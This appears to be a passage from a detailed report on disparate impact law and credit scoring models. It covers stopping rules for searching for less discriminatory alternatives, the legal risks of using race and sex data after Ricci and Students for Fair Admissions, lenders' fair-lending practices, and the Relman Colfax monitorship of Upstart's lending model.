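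Laufer and colleagues think the difficulty of finding the model with the smallest possible gap will seldom help a lender's defense. They prove that a fast method can get as close to that gap as anyone likes. If the smallest possible gap is 10 points, for example, a method with a tolerance of 1% finds a model with a gap of at most 10.1 points. A court that requires an alternative to be significantly less discriminatory would ignore the remaining 0.1 points.

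The argument convincingly answers the claim that searching is hopeless, but it does not give lenders a practical method, because the proof of the fast approximation also assumes that they know every type's true chance of repaying. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge this and refer to other researchers' methods for learning fairer models from ordinary data. A lender with a boosted-tree model can therefore search productively, but it cannot prove that it has found the least discriminatory model.

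### A rule for when to stop

If a lender cannot prove that no alternative exists, it may still be able to show that further searching is not worthwhile. Hays and colleagues propose a rule for lenders that search by retraining. Let c be the cost of training one more model and b the value of reducing the gap by one percentage point. The lender may stop when

expected reduction from one more model ≤ c / b

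Suppose another model costs $100 and the lender values each point by which the gap narrows at $1,000. The lender may stop searching when it expects the next model to narrow the gap by 0.1 points or less.

The lender does not know the expected reduction, so Hays and colleagues calculate an upper limit. The expected reduction is the chance that the next model beats the best so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. After t models (with t greater than 1), the limit on that chance is

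p = 1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

where δ is the accepted risk that the limit is wrong, such as 5%. The improvement cannot be larger than the gap that remains. Multiplying p by the smallest gap so far therefore gives a limit on the expected reduction. The table assumes that the smallest gap is 12 points.

| Models trained | Limit on the chance of a better model | Limit on the expected reduction |
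|---|---|---|
| 11 | 41% | 4.9 points |
| 61 | 11% | 1.3 points |
| 101 | 7.3% | 0.9 points |
| 1,001 | 1.0% | 0.1 points |

If training draws its models independently, the 62nd has on average a 1 in 62 chance of being the best so far. The limit is much higher because it allows for a run of bad luck. It also remains valid whenever the lender decides to stop, so the lender can look at the results after every model.

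Hays and colleagues had already trained thousands of models to draw from, so they could calculate the true expected reduction in their experiments. After about 60 models, the expected reduction from each new model was only hundredths of a percentage point in every case, and in several cases it was already tiny after fewer than ten. A lender following the rule would generally train tens of models more than necessary, and the rule performed worse with logistic regressions and mortgage data.

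The extra training can cost the lender more than eliminating the disparity is worth to it. With the prices above, a lender whose smallest gap stayed at 12 points would need about 1,200 models to bring the limit down to 0.1 points. The search would cost about $120,000, but eliminating the gap would be worth only $12,000 to the lender. This ratio of about ten to one changes slowly with the prices because a lender that values fairness more must also search longer.

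A lender can reduce the cost by making assumptions. For instance, assuming that very good models are at least as rare as slightly worse ones halves the limit on the expected reduction. Hays and colleagues also tried estimating the likely improvement from the models already trained, but this gave slightly worse results. Computing may be cheap. They estimate that their small models cost about $0.00004 each, though a lender's models would cost more.

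The lender also doesn't have to decide in advance how much it would pay to reduce the gap. If it stops after 61 models with a gap of 12 points, the rule supports its decision only if one more model would cost more than the lender would pay to reduce the gap by 1.3 points. A court could ask whether that amount is a reasonable value to put on reducing discrimination.

The certificate covers only the training procedure the lender chose, not other features, better data, a different target or another kind of model. If a lender varied only the random seed of a program that produces almost the same model every time, it would get a valid certificate after enough runs, even though adding one feature might have halved the gap. The guarantee also assumes that a model's measured gap reasonably estimates its true gap, and it does not cover a search in which earlier results determine what the analyst tries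 next.

Hays and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and present the rule as one part of a wider search. The rule is most useful for showing that a lender has retrained enough and should look for improvements elsewhere.

### Who should search

Black and colleagues argue that lenders should have a legal duty to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory alternatives before they use a model. A lender has the data and the staff, and it already compares many versions of a model to find the most accurate one. Measuring disparity in the same comparison would add little work. Under their proposal, a lender that could not show it had searched would fail at step two, and plaintiffs could still offer an alternative the lender had missed at step three.

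The duty would require a lender to have procedures for:

- collecting or estimating applicants' demographic data, and protecting it
- measuring disparities before the model's launch and throughout its use
- searching for alternatives, and recording why the search ended
- deciding when to adopt an alternative, and putting it into use

Black and colleagues would presume that a lender without these procedures had not done its duty. They would expect more effort when the disparity is larger, and would always expect steps that pay for themselves, such as collecting extra data that make the model more accurate. Under their proposal, a lender that launched a model without searching could not object to the cost of replacing it. Employment law provides a precedent, since the 1978 guidelines that introduced the four-fifths rule also told employers to look for less harmful alternatives when validating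 a test.

Fagan objects that this lets the lender, which has the most to gain from stopping early, decide when to stop. Searching costs the lender money, and a lender that profits from discrimination has a reason to be dishonest about what it found. Requiring only a reasonable search would limit the lender's costs but increase public costs, because a court would have to examine the model, the data and the record of the search to decide whether the lender had done enough.

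Fagan would leave the burden with plaintiffs and hold a competition between models. The court would set aside test data that neither side could see, and each side would build a model from its own training data. The winner would be the model that met the lender's goal while relying least on proxies for the protected characteristic, although a court could judge the models by approval gaps instead. Hiding the test data would stop a plaintiff from winning with a model that had memorised the existing records.

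The competition would be expensive, however, because someone would have to assemble test data that represent the lender's applicants, including their groups and outcomes. The two sides would probably dispute those data. Fagan suggests that plaintiffs could train their models on public datasets, but these rarely contain the features a particular lender uses. He expects class actions, contingency fees or a philanthropist to cover the cost. These might pay for a case against a large lender, but they would do little for people refused by a small one.

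Black and colleagues have the better argument about who can search most cheaply, but Fagan has good reason to distrust a lender's account of its own search. A court could require the lender to search and then judge the result on data hidden from the lender. The stopping rule might also reduce the enforcement costs that worry Fagan, since a judge could use a calculation to check part of the decision to stop.

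A duty to search would also need a rule about rejected models. Black and colleagues would let a court treat a rejected alternative as evidence against the lender, which would then have to show why it needed the more discriminatory model. But in experiments by Laufer and colleagues, an honest search often passed over a model that later proved less discriminatory. If every such model counted against the lender, lenders would be safest training very few models. A court could avoid this by considering only the measurements the lender had when it chose its model.

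### Plaintiffs without the model or the data

As long as plaintiffs must find the alternative, they need information that lenders usually treat as a trade secret. The integer program somewhat reduces what they need, since they can do without the lender's model if they have its error rates and suitable records. But they still need data on the lender's applicants, which they might get only through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence from the other.

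*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for plaintiffs who cannot afford to train a model as large as the defendant's. The method is meant to show that a better model exists without building one. Plaintiffs would need some test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the size of the defendant's model and training set.

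The method borrows the idea of a scaling law, a formula that predicts how a model's performance improves with its size and training data. Cen and colleagues measure performance by "cross-entropy loss", which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to what actually happens. For each possible gap in approval rates, they estimate the lowest loss that a model could achieve:

lowest loss = C + A/N^α + A/D^β + s(gap)

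N is the number of adjustable values (parameters) in the model, D is the number of training records, and s is a curve describing the trade-off between loss and disparity. The formula has seven unknown constants, three of them in s, so the plaintiffs could estimate them from as few as seven small models. They would then put the defendant's N and D into the formula.

Suppose the plaintiffs train models with a gap of five points, all on the same amount of data. Their best models have a loss of 0.230 with 2,500 parameters and 0.220 with 10,000. If α is 0.5, A must be 1, and the formula predicts a loss of 0.211 with a million parameters. The defendant's model has a million parameters, a loss of 0.215 and a gap of 12 points. The plaintiffs could argue that the defendant could have reduced its gap to five points and made slightly better predictions.

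Cen and colleagues tested the formula only on 10,000 synthetic records. It matched the results fairly well as they changed the size of the model, but they did not vary the amount of data. They also found that quite different constants could fit the same results, so the plaintiffs and the defendant might both fit the formula correctly and make different predictions about the large model.

The method is designed for large neural networks, such as those that screen job applicants' videos. Most credit scoring models are much smaller, and plaintiffs with enough data could train a rival boosted-tree model on an ordinary computer. Their main problem is getting the data. The scaling law reduces how much they need, but they still need some. A lower cross-entropy loss also does not guarantee a higher profit, because the loss depends on predictions for everyone, not only on who gets a loan.

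Courts might not accept a predicted model as an alternative, since they have rejected hypothetical alternatives before. Cen and colleagues concede they cannot say how judges will respond. They suggest that plaintiffs could also use the prediction earlier in a case, to persuade a judge to order the defendant to hand over the model and data needed to build a real alternative.

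## Whether lenders may use race and sex data to reduce a disparity

To show that the rival model was less discriminatory, the plaintiffs' statistician had to know or estimate which applicants belonged to group B. A lender that searches for such a model needs the same information. But ECOA forbids lenders from discriminating against "any applicant", which includes members of group A. The rival model approves 120 fewer of them, and one of those 120 could sue, claiming the lender refused her because of her race.

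Her chances depend largely on what the lender did with the group data. It could have used them in four ways:

- to measure a model's results for each group
- to choose among finished models that its staff had built without group data
- to train a model that never receives a new applicant's race or sex
- to give the model race or sex as an input when it scores applicants

Measuring lending results by group carries the least risk of a disparate treatment claim because it doesn't affect anyone's application. But if the lender finds a gap and does nothing, the measurements can become evidence for a disparate impact claim. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing without a legal mandate could add to a firm's legal risk. Disputes are harder to resolve when a lender acts on the results.

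### The case against choosing a model for its racial effects

Suppose the lender has two finished models, neither of which uses race, and chooses one because it approves more applicants from group B. The main authority against this choice is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven tested firefighters for promotion, and white candidates scored higher as a group than Black candidates. The city discarded the results and promoted nobody because it feared a disparate impact suit. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

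The Supreme Court ruled five to four that New Haven had committed disparate treatment under Title VII. An employer may take such a step only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. New Haven lacked that basis because the tests were job related and the city had no strong evidence of an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative.

An applicant in group A could argue that the lender did the same thing. It had a working test, looked at the race of those who passed, and replaced the test. If the rival model had moved 120 loans from group B to group A instead, the lender would have kept its current model. The lender's choice of model, and so who got a loan, therefore depended on race.

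The neutrality of both models is not a sufficient defense for the lender. If it had chosen between two neutral models to approve fewer people from group B, nearly everyone would call that disparate treatment. The applicant asks for the same protection for group A.

*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, helps her. The Court reasoned that a college with a limited number of places cannot favor some applicants because of their race without disadvantaging others. Fagan illustrates this with two applicants identical except for race. Admitting one for being Native American means rejecting the other for not being Native American. The rival model makes the same number of loans as the current one, so every additional loan to group B means one fewer to group A. A lender has more freedom than a college,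 though, because it could lower its threshold and make more loans.

Some opponents also argue that a law that pushes lenders into such choices is unconstitutional. In *Ricci*, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in a concurring opinion that Title VII's disparate impact provisions "place a racial thumb on the scales". He predicted a "war" between disparate impact and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

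*Inclusive Communities* (2015) is harder to interpret. Opponents of the disparate impact test cite Justice Kennedy's warning about racial quotas as an admission that the test encourages race-conscious decisions. Supporters reply that he kept the test and guarded against quotas by requiring "robust causality". He also accepted that housing authorities may pursue racial integration by race-neutral means. Supporters read the decision more accurately, but its warning about quotas would count against a lender that aimed for a fixed approval rate in group B.

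The Court has since moved further towards Scalia's view. Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, point to *Louisiana v. Callais*, a voting rights case from April 2026. The Court narrowed the circumstances in which the Voting Rights Act requires a state to consider race when drawing an electoral district, and told judges to focus on evidence of present-day intentional discrimination. Five weeks later, the Court referred to "our colorblind Constitution" in an unsigned order.

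Banks and colleagues apply this reasoning to an employer whose screening model selects white applicants at a much higher rate than Black applicants. The employer either retrains the model on reweighted data or switches to a less accurate model with a smaller gap in selection rates. Banks and colleagues think a court could treat either step as racial discrimination, though they oppose that result. *Callais* concerned electoral districts and did not change the FHA or Title VII, so a court would have to extend the ruling to apply it to a credit model.

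In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment are unconstitutional because they push employers to make race-based decisions. Three days later, the office concluded in a second opinion that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) does not create disparate impact liability.

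According to Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026), the DOJ opinion would allow liability only where the effects support "a strong inference of intentional discrimination". Applied to credit, this would give lenders a reason not to search for alternative models, because finding an equally good one and rejecting it would create evidence of bad intent. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law claims survive the opinion, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the opinion does not bind courts.

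### The reply

Black and colleagues give the fullest reply, arguing that the decision in *Ricci* depended on timing. The firefighters had already taken the test, some after spending considerable time and money on it. The Court stressed "the high, and justified, expectations of the candidates who had participated". It also said an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to provide "a fair opportunity for all individuals, regardless of their race". The Court seemed to approve of New Haven's decision to oversample minority firefighters when designing the written test.

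A lender is still designing its test when it compares models on past applicants and uses the one it selects only for future applicants. Nobody has a justified expectation that the lender will use a particular model. Under the alternative model, changing only an applicant's race would not change her result. The universities in *Students for Fair Admissions*, by contrast, had used race as "a determinative tip" for some applicants, according to Black and colleagues.

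Black and colleagues compare choosing a model to choosing a site for a new school. Several conservative justices have accepted that a government may consider racial integration when it picks a site, because this does not assign any child to a school by race. Black and colleagues also rely on the law professor Sonja Starr, who argues that *Students for Fair Admissions* restricts the means of pursuing racial diversity but does not forbid noticing a racial disparity and reducing it by race-neutral means.

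Pauline Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, adds that an algorithm is not a neutral measure of merit even before its builders consider race, because it reflects their choices. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, considers whether an employer may use race in an algorithm to offset a disparity. Fagan reads Bent as requiring the usual justifications for affirmative action. Kim objects that courts should first ask whether a particular use of race is discrimination, and demand such a justification only if it is.

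The reply is persuasive about *Ricci* but does not fully answer the argument from symmetry. A lender that chose a neutral model to exclude group B would also give any two people with identical files the same result, but it would still be liable. The defense therefore has to rest partly on the lender's purpose, and it must treat removing an unnecessary barrier as different from creating one. Banks and colleagues show that the Court has for decades rejected a similar distinction between benign and harmful uses of race.

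The reply is also strongest when the models perform equally well, because the lender can then say that it did not reject a better model. The hypothetical lender's rival model is expected to produce six more defaults and $6,000 less profit. A lender that accepts this cost to help group B looks more like it is paying for a racial result.

The people who lose out may not be hard to identify, either. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that algorithms suit disparate impact claims because anyone with access can run them again on the same people. If the lender kept its old model, an applicant in group A could likewise have her file scored by both models and prove that only the new one rejected her.

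Under existing cases, a lender probably may choose a less discriminatory model before putting it into use. *Ricci* expressly allows for this kind of design, and the Supreme Court has not withdrawn that passage. But a majority that took the symmetry argument seriously could forbid the choice without departing far from the Court's recent decisions.

Who proposes the new model may also matter. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Less Discriminatory Alternative*, King and Wang (2023) read *Ricci*, an employment case, as creating separate standards for workers and employers. On their reading, workers must offer a viable substitute for a discriminatory procedure, while an employer that acts on its own must show that it offers an acceptable remedy for past discrimination. If courts applied this to credit, a lender might find it harder to justify adopting the new model voluntarily than after plaintiffs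 had proposed it.

### Using group data in training

A lender that trains its model with a penalty for disparity uses group data more directly, because the race or sex of past applicants helps to set the model's weights. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that people in the industry do not think they are allowed to do this. Other participants said regulators wanted lenders to reduce bias but had not fully approved many of the newer methods.

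Training a model with a penalty on the gap between groups can differ very little from choosing among finished models. A lender might train 1,000 models without group data and pick the one with the smallest gap, or train one model with the penalty and arrive at the same weights, so every future applicant would get the same decision. One institution in the interviews let its modelers use a tool that estimated disparities without showing them anyone's race, but limited the number of runs. The institution's lawyer feared that someone who ran it 150 times would have "a backhanded way of getting to the demographic information".

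It is hard to see why the law should approve one of two identical models and condemn the other when the lender built both for the same purpose. But a training penalty would be harder to explain in court than a search, because the lender's code would show that race helped set the weights. A large penalty can also produce a model that no search among accurate models would have found.

In the invented town, the model without a penalty approves warehouse and car plant workers, 4% of whom default. With a large enough penalty on the gap between women and men, the training program would favor hospital workers over car plant workers, although 8% of hospital workers default. The lender would then approve 100 women and 100 men. The hospital workers would gain only because 90 of the 100 are women. The model would not receive anyone's sex, but it would use working in the north for monthly pay as a proxy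 for being female. A refused car plant worker would have a good case that the lender had discriminated by proxy.

Training with group data can also make a model depend less on a protected characteristic. Fagan describes a method where an analyst includes the characteristic during training and removes its contribution before the lender uses the model. In his example of the bank whose model used two features that revealed who was divorced, the model would no longer penalise divorced people through their names and accounts, but it would need other features to predict anything.

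This method should be easier to defend than a penalty, since its purpose is to stop the model from using group membership. But Fagan cites research showing that it often works properly only if the protected characteristic is unrelated to the other features, which is seldom true of race. It would also not help the women in the invented town, because they default as often as men with the same employer, so sex would have no separate effect for the analyst to remove.

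### Fagan's test for proxies

Fagan proposes that courts compare models that use only neutral features and prefer the one with the least "proxy power", meaning the one whose predictions depend least on information about race. This approach avoids adjusting models. He starts from a warning in *Students for Fair Admissions* that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". The warning applies equally whether a college uses neutral features to admit more people of one race or fewer.

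He would treat a near-perfect substitute for a protected characteristic as the characteristic itself, so using it would be disparate treatment regardless of motive. His example is an accent that reveals national origin 95% of the time. In the invented town, place and pay together reveal sex 90% of the time, so the penalised model might fall under this rule. For weaker proxies, he would require a lender with two equally accurate models to use the one with less proxy power.

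One of Fagan's measures of a model's proxy power is how much more of the variation in repayment is explained when race is added to the model's features. If the features explain 65% of the variation and adding race raises the total to 70%, the model's proxy power is five percentage points. Fagan suggests that the law might eventually set a cap, perhaps of 5%, below which courts would ignore differences between models and lenders could stop searching for alternatives.

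This measure fails in Fagan's own example of the bank. Changes of last name and joint accounts already explain all the variation in default, so adding marital status explains nothing more and the measured proxy power is zero, even though both features work only as proxies. Fagan warns that the measure can be inaccurate and describes another that combines each feature's correlation with the protected characteristic and its importance in the model. That measure would identify both features as proxies. A court that adopted his standard would have to choose its measure carefully.

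His standard could still help a lender explain its choice of model. If the rival model relies less on race than the current one, the lender can say that it adopted the rival to reduce the influence of race. That reason fits a colorblind reading of the law better than wanting to make more loans to group B does. But the model with less proxy power will not always have the smaller approval gap, and the lender still needs group data to compare the two models.

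The CFPB's 2026 rule makes the lender's reasons more important because it still prohibits intentional proxies. The word "advantaging" in its new comment could cover a model that a lender trained to favor signs of belonging to group B. The lender could respond that predictors of repayment are not proxies merely because the lender also looked at the approval rates they produced. That response is stronger for a model built without group data than for one trained with a large penalty.

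### Giving the model race or sex

A lender could also keep its current model and use a different cutoff for each group. With the bell curves used earlier, cutoffs of about 560 for group B and about 578 for group A would produce the rival's approval rates of 48% and 58.5%. An applicant with a score of 570 would get a loan if she belonged to group B, but not if she belonged to group A. Adding about 18 points to every score in group B would have the same effect.

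This is disparate treatment in the ordinary sense. The lender might defend it as a remedy for an unjustified disparity, but *Students for Fair Admissions* makes that defense very weak for race. Black and colleagues note that the Constitution is less strict about sex, and applies no heightened standard to some characteristics, such as age. This difference would matter in a constitutional challenge to a law, but it would not help a lender sued under ECOA, which bans disparate treatment by both race and sex and makes only a limited exception for age.

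Lenders may not use race or sex data to make risk estimates more accurate, either. Coots and colleagues found that adding race and sex could correct the errors in their reconstruction of an online platform's risk estimates, but they concluded that doing so would violate fair lending law. The correction would also have raised Black borrowers' estimated risk, so using race to improve accuracy can widen a racial gap.

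### Which route is safest

The table compares the ways in which the invented lender could try to move 120 loans from group A to group B.

| Use of group data | What the lender does | Best argument for a refused applicant in group A | Risk of a disparate treatment claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring results | Learns that its AIR is 0.70, but moves no loans | None | Very low |
| Choosing among finished models | Adopts the rival for future applications | The lender chose the model because of race | Moderate |
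| Training with a penalty | Trains a model until the approval gap falls to 10.5 points | Race helped to set the weights, perhaps through proxies | Higher |
| Using race as an input | Approves group B above 560 and group A above 578 | The lender refused her with a score that it accepts from group B | Very high |

Choosing among finished models is the legally safest way to reduce a disparity, and using race as an input is the riskiest. The lender can reduce its risk further by testing the models on past applicants and announcing the change before it scores anyone with the new model. If it scored this month's applicants with the current model, saw the results by race and then rescored them with the new model, it would come close to repeating what New Haven did.

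A lender should also avoid setting a target. The rival's AIR of 0.82 is just above four-fifths, and a lender that stopped searching once it passed that mark could be accused of using a quota. Black and colleagues say their proposed duty to search does not require racially balanced results, and they accept that explicit racial quotas are unlawful.

The lender's position also depends on the kind of loan. If a court treated the switch as disparate treatment, a mortgage lender could try to meet the *Ricci* standard by showing that it faced liability under the FHA. It would have better evidence than New Haven did, because it had measured the disparity and found a workable alternative. A car lender that made the same switch in August 2026 would have more difficulty, because the effects test did not apply under Regulation B at that time. It would need to show a strong basis for expecting liability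 under state law, or for expecting courts to reject the CFPB's reading of ECOA.

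## What lenders and federal examiners did in practice

Hardly any court has compared two credit models under ECOA, but lenders and federal examiners had been making such comparisons for years before the CFPB changed Regulation B. Most of this work isn't public because examinations are confidential. The best public evidence comes from the interview study by Black and colleagues and the reports of a monitor who tested the online lender Upstart's model.

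The 35 people in the interview study came from dozens of organisations, but none worked for a smaller lender or a state regulator. Of the more than 100 people invited, those who agreed to talk may work for firms that take fair lending more seriously than most.

### Examinations and lawsuits

Financial regulators can inspect a lender routinely, whether or not they suspect it of wrongdoing, while the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission rarely investigates an employer unless a worker complains. Examiners review the lender's models and tests, tell it to correct weaknesses, and can turn the matter into an enforcement case if the lender does not.

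Participants told Black and colleagues that these examinations drove their work far more than private lawsuits did. One lawyer said that "we go through fair lending exams all the time" and that the bank searched for alternative models mainly to avoid an unpleasant exam. Another lawyer's team used other companies' settlements to persuade colleagues to raise standards. Every interviewee from a lender covered by the law described a dedicated fair lending team.

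ECOA protects several characteristics besides race and sex, but one engineer said that firms tested mainly for those two because "the regulators are fine with what we're doing".

### From triage to a new model

A lender usually began by rating each model's legal risk, which was higher the more directly the model affected consumers. Staff then reviewed the model's features. Some institutions kept color-coded lists: red features were banned, yellow ones needed further analysis, and green ones had a clear connection to credit. Lenders also ran a full disparate impact analysis on the riskiest models, such as those for approvals and pricing, typically using the adverse impact ratio (AIR) and the standardized mean difference (SMD).

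One institution instead compared a model's predicted default rate for each group with that group's past default rate. If the predicted gap between groups was no wider than the historical gap, the institution considered the model low risk. This check gives some evidence of whether the predictions are justified, but a model could pass it and still produce a very large gap in approvals.

Lenders that found a disparity generally looked for a less discriminatory model. Most participants searched by removing one feature at a time, though many thought this no longer worked for complex models. A former regulator said this method "tends to be as far as companies go". A few firms trained thousands of candidates and, among those that performed within 1% or 2% of the best, chose the one with the smallest disparity. One engineer's firm set a limit on the number of models it would try and treated the completed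 search as evidence that it could not have done better.

Many lenders also kept a firewall between the modelers and the compliance staff who tested for discrimination. Modelers could not see data on race or ethnicity, and at some firms they could not see the test results either. One engineer said that if a model failed, the modelers "would just be told to change the model" without learning what was wrong with it.

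The firewall between model building and disparity testing was meant to prevent disparate treatment by keeping race out of the model. It may have been tolerable when a scorecard had a dozen characteristics, but participants found it slow and wasteful with larger models. One engineer cited it as one reason for leaving a job. Some firms had begun to let a single team build the most accurate model it could and then test it for disparities.

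The legal protection may also be weaker than it looks, since compliance staff can still reject a model because of its results by race.

### Disputes over small losses of accuracy

Lenders did not necessarily use an alternative once one was found. The fair lending team gave advice, and business executives could reject it and accept the legal risk. One vendor called the question of how much accuracy a lender should give up "the source of half of my misery in life", and the teams argued about it constantly with modelers.

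Some modelers would accept no loss in predictive performance. If the current model had a KS statistic of 0.50, they would reject an alternative with 0.49. KS measures how well a score separates defaulters from repayers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The same vendor had heard modelers argue that a difference of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful.

Fair lending staff replied that lenders let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or even 5% before they rebuild it. They asked why lenders who accept that loss as a model ages would not accept it to reduce a disparity. The comparison is useful but not conclusive, because rebuilding a model costs money and a lender may tolerate an aging model for a while even though it would prefer a more accurate one.

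Black and colleagues also found that some firms measured performance by AUC or KS, some by accuracy, and others by forecast dollar losses. In the invented example, a lender that tolerates a performance drop of up to 2% would accept the plaintiffs' rival model if it measured accuracy, but reject it if it measured profit, which falls by 2.1%.

### How the Upstart monitorship began

Upstart's lending platform uses a machine learning model to evaluate applicants for partner banks, based on their education as well as their credit. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that applicants who had attended minority-serving colleges paid more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed the finding. Several Democratic senators then wrote to Upstart and other companies about their use of education data.

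The NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, shared the advocacy group's concerns. On 1 December 2020, the two groups and Upstart agreed to appoint the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor. The agreement was to last two years from the first periodic report (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020). Relman Colfax worked with the data science company Sentrana and with BLDS, which is now among the companies suing the CFPB over its 2026 rule.

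At the time, Upstart also had a "no-action letter" from the CFPB, which protected it from fair lending charges over its underwriting algorithm. The CFPB later ended this protection at Upstart's request because the company wanted to change its models.

Before the monitor began testing, Upstart had already stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and started grouping them by graduates' incomes. It had also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to the same minority group. For example, if graduates of these colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000, a minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above its group's average. The model would treat it like a college outside the group whose graduates earn $55,000, which is also 10% above average.

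The adjustment depends on each college's racial make-up, so a refused applicant from another college might call it disparate treatment. The monitor tested only the revised model, so it could not determine whether the changes had reduced any disparity.

### What the monitor found

Upstart's model predicts how likely an applicant is to default or to repay early, since early repayment reduces the interest a lender earns. A pricing program then turns these predictions into an interest rate. The applicant receives an offer if at least one eligible lender allows a rate that high.

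Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), the second of its four reports, describes the tests. The monitor took applicants from early 2021 and assigned them all the same loan amount and term. It left out applicants whom every partner bank would have rejected under its own rules, because the model did not cause those rejections. It estimated race and ethnicity with BISG and sex from first names, and calculated age from dates of birth.

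The monitor treated a gap in approvals as large enough to matter if the adverse impact ratio was below 0.90, a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule. It reasoned that an employer may struggle to find out whether a different hiring test would work, while a lender can build another credit model and measure the results. For interest rates, the threshold was a standardized mean difference above 0.30.

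These thresholds also made it easier to accept an alternative model. In the monitor's example, a new model raises the AIR for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the AIR for women from 0.99 to 0.98. The effect on women could rule out the new model if every small disparity counted, but it would not under a threshold of 0.90.

The AIR for Black applicants was below 0.90 in early 2021 and still below it a year later. Women also had lower approval rates than men, but neither that gap nor any difference in interest rates crossed the threshold. The monitor did not publish the ratios themselves. Upstart called the approval gap "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities" in a statement quoted in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

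The monitor also looked for proxies and found no single feature likely to be standing in for race, national origin or sex. Some features predicted whether a borrower was at least 62, so the monitor retrained the model on older and younger borrowers separately. The features still improved its predictions, which suggests they did more than reveal age. But the monitor tested features only one at a time, and acknowledged that combinations of features, like place and pay in the invented town, could still act as proxies.

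### Two alternative models

Because of the gap for Black applicants, the monitor searched for alternative models by trying many combinations of features and adjusting the model's settings. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the third report, focuses on two of these alternatives. It compares them with Upstart's model using the company's own confidential measure of error, which combines errors in predicting default and early repayment.

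| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| AIR for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, with every group at 0.90 or above |
| Loan offers accepted | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so it would have gained directly from either model. The banks and investors that supply the money would have borne the expected losses. Upstart argued that these funders care a great deal about accuracy and might take their money elsewhere.

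The profit estimates assume that the predictions of Upstart's existing model were correct. The monitor had reason to doubt this, because that model and both alternatives predicted more defaults than occurred, and Model 4 overestimated them the least. When predicting only default, Model 2 was about as accurate as Upstart's model, so its extra error apparently came from predicting early repayment.

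Another test suggested that small differences in error might not last. The monitor trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the simplified model's on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019. The monitor recognised that this was weak evidence because it had used later data to decide which features the alternative should leave out.

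The monitor concluded that it would probably have recommended Model 2 but not Model 4. By then Upstart had replaced the model under review, so the monitor recommended that Upstart apply the same method to its future models.

### The disagreement about accuracy

Upstart rejected the part of the monitor's method that determined how much accuracy an alternative model could lose. A model's measured error varies with the data used to test it. Upstart divides its records into parts, or folds, trains the model on all but one, tests it on the remaining one, and repeats this for every fold. With five folds, the average error had a standard error of 10 points. The monitor would accept an alternative whose average error was within 10 points of the existing model's, reasoning that Upstart was already willing to use a model whose performance might vary by that much.

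Upstart instead compared the two models on the same folds and tested whether the difference between them could be due to chance. An invented example shows why the two methods can give different answers.

| | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Fold 4 | Fold 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model's error | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 100 |
| Alternative's error | 85 | 95 | 105 | 115 | 125 | 105 |

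The existing model's average has a standard error of about 7 points, so the monitor would accept the alternative, but Upstart would reject it because the alternative is worse on every fold.

Upstart's fold-by-fold comparison is the better way to test whether one model is less accurate than another, because it removes the variation that comes from some folds being harder for both models to predict. But a reliable difference can be too small to matter, which was the monitor's main point. The legal test was whether an alternative could "reasonably" serve the lender's need as well, so a statistically detectable difference did not by itself rule one out.

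The monitor's interval is not a good answer to that question either, because more data would normally narrow it by reducing the standard error. The monitor's own calculation gave an interval of about 5 points with 15 folds, instead of 10 with five. A large lender would therefore have to accept a smaller loss of accuracy than a small one, even if the same loss would cost it a smaller share of its profit.

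Both sides could also cite business practice. Upstart normally replaced a model only if the new one reduced error by at least one point, so it evidently valued small improvements. But the monitor knew of lenders that would accept an alternative model unless its KS fell by 5% or more. The estimated 3.6% loss of profit, though flawed, is probably the most useful figure for a court, because a judge can weigh money against the number of additional people who would get loans.

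### How the monitorship ended

The monitorship ended on 27 March 2024 without agreement on this point. The final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), says that Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations. The company improved the tests it runs before each model update and agreed to search for alternatives whenever a group's AIR fell below 0.90.

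Upstart planned to use its most advanced search method only when the AIR was below 0.80 or when the model overestimated a protected group's risk of default. In other cases with an AIR between 0.80 and 0.90, it planned to use a more traditional method, citing cost. The monitor recommended the advanced method in those cases too. *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing*, an undated article on Upstart's website, reports that removing features had not meaningfully improved fairness and that adjusting settings had helped only slightly. If the traditional search used these techniques, it was unlikely to improve fairness much.

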